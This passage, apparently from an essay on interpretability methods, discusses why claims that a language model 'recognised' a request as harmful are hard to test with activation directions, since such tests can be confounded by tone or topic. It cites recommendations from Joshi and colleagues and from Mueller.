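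Claims about concepts are harder still. "The model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful" does not specify any activations, so someone has to decide which internal state counts as recognising harm. A direction that makes the model refuse may also affect other things, and several different directions may work. If the texts about harmful requests also share a tone or topic, the experiment may not separate harm from these properties. Joshi and colleagues recommend using examples in which concepts vary enough to tell them apart, and testing whether a direction still works on other kinds of text. Mueller's view is right for a specified change to a recorded run, but the warning from Joshi and colleagues applies when that change is used to support a claim about what the model recognised.
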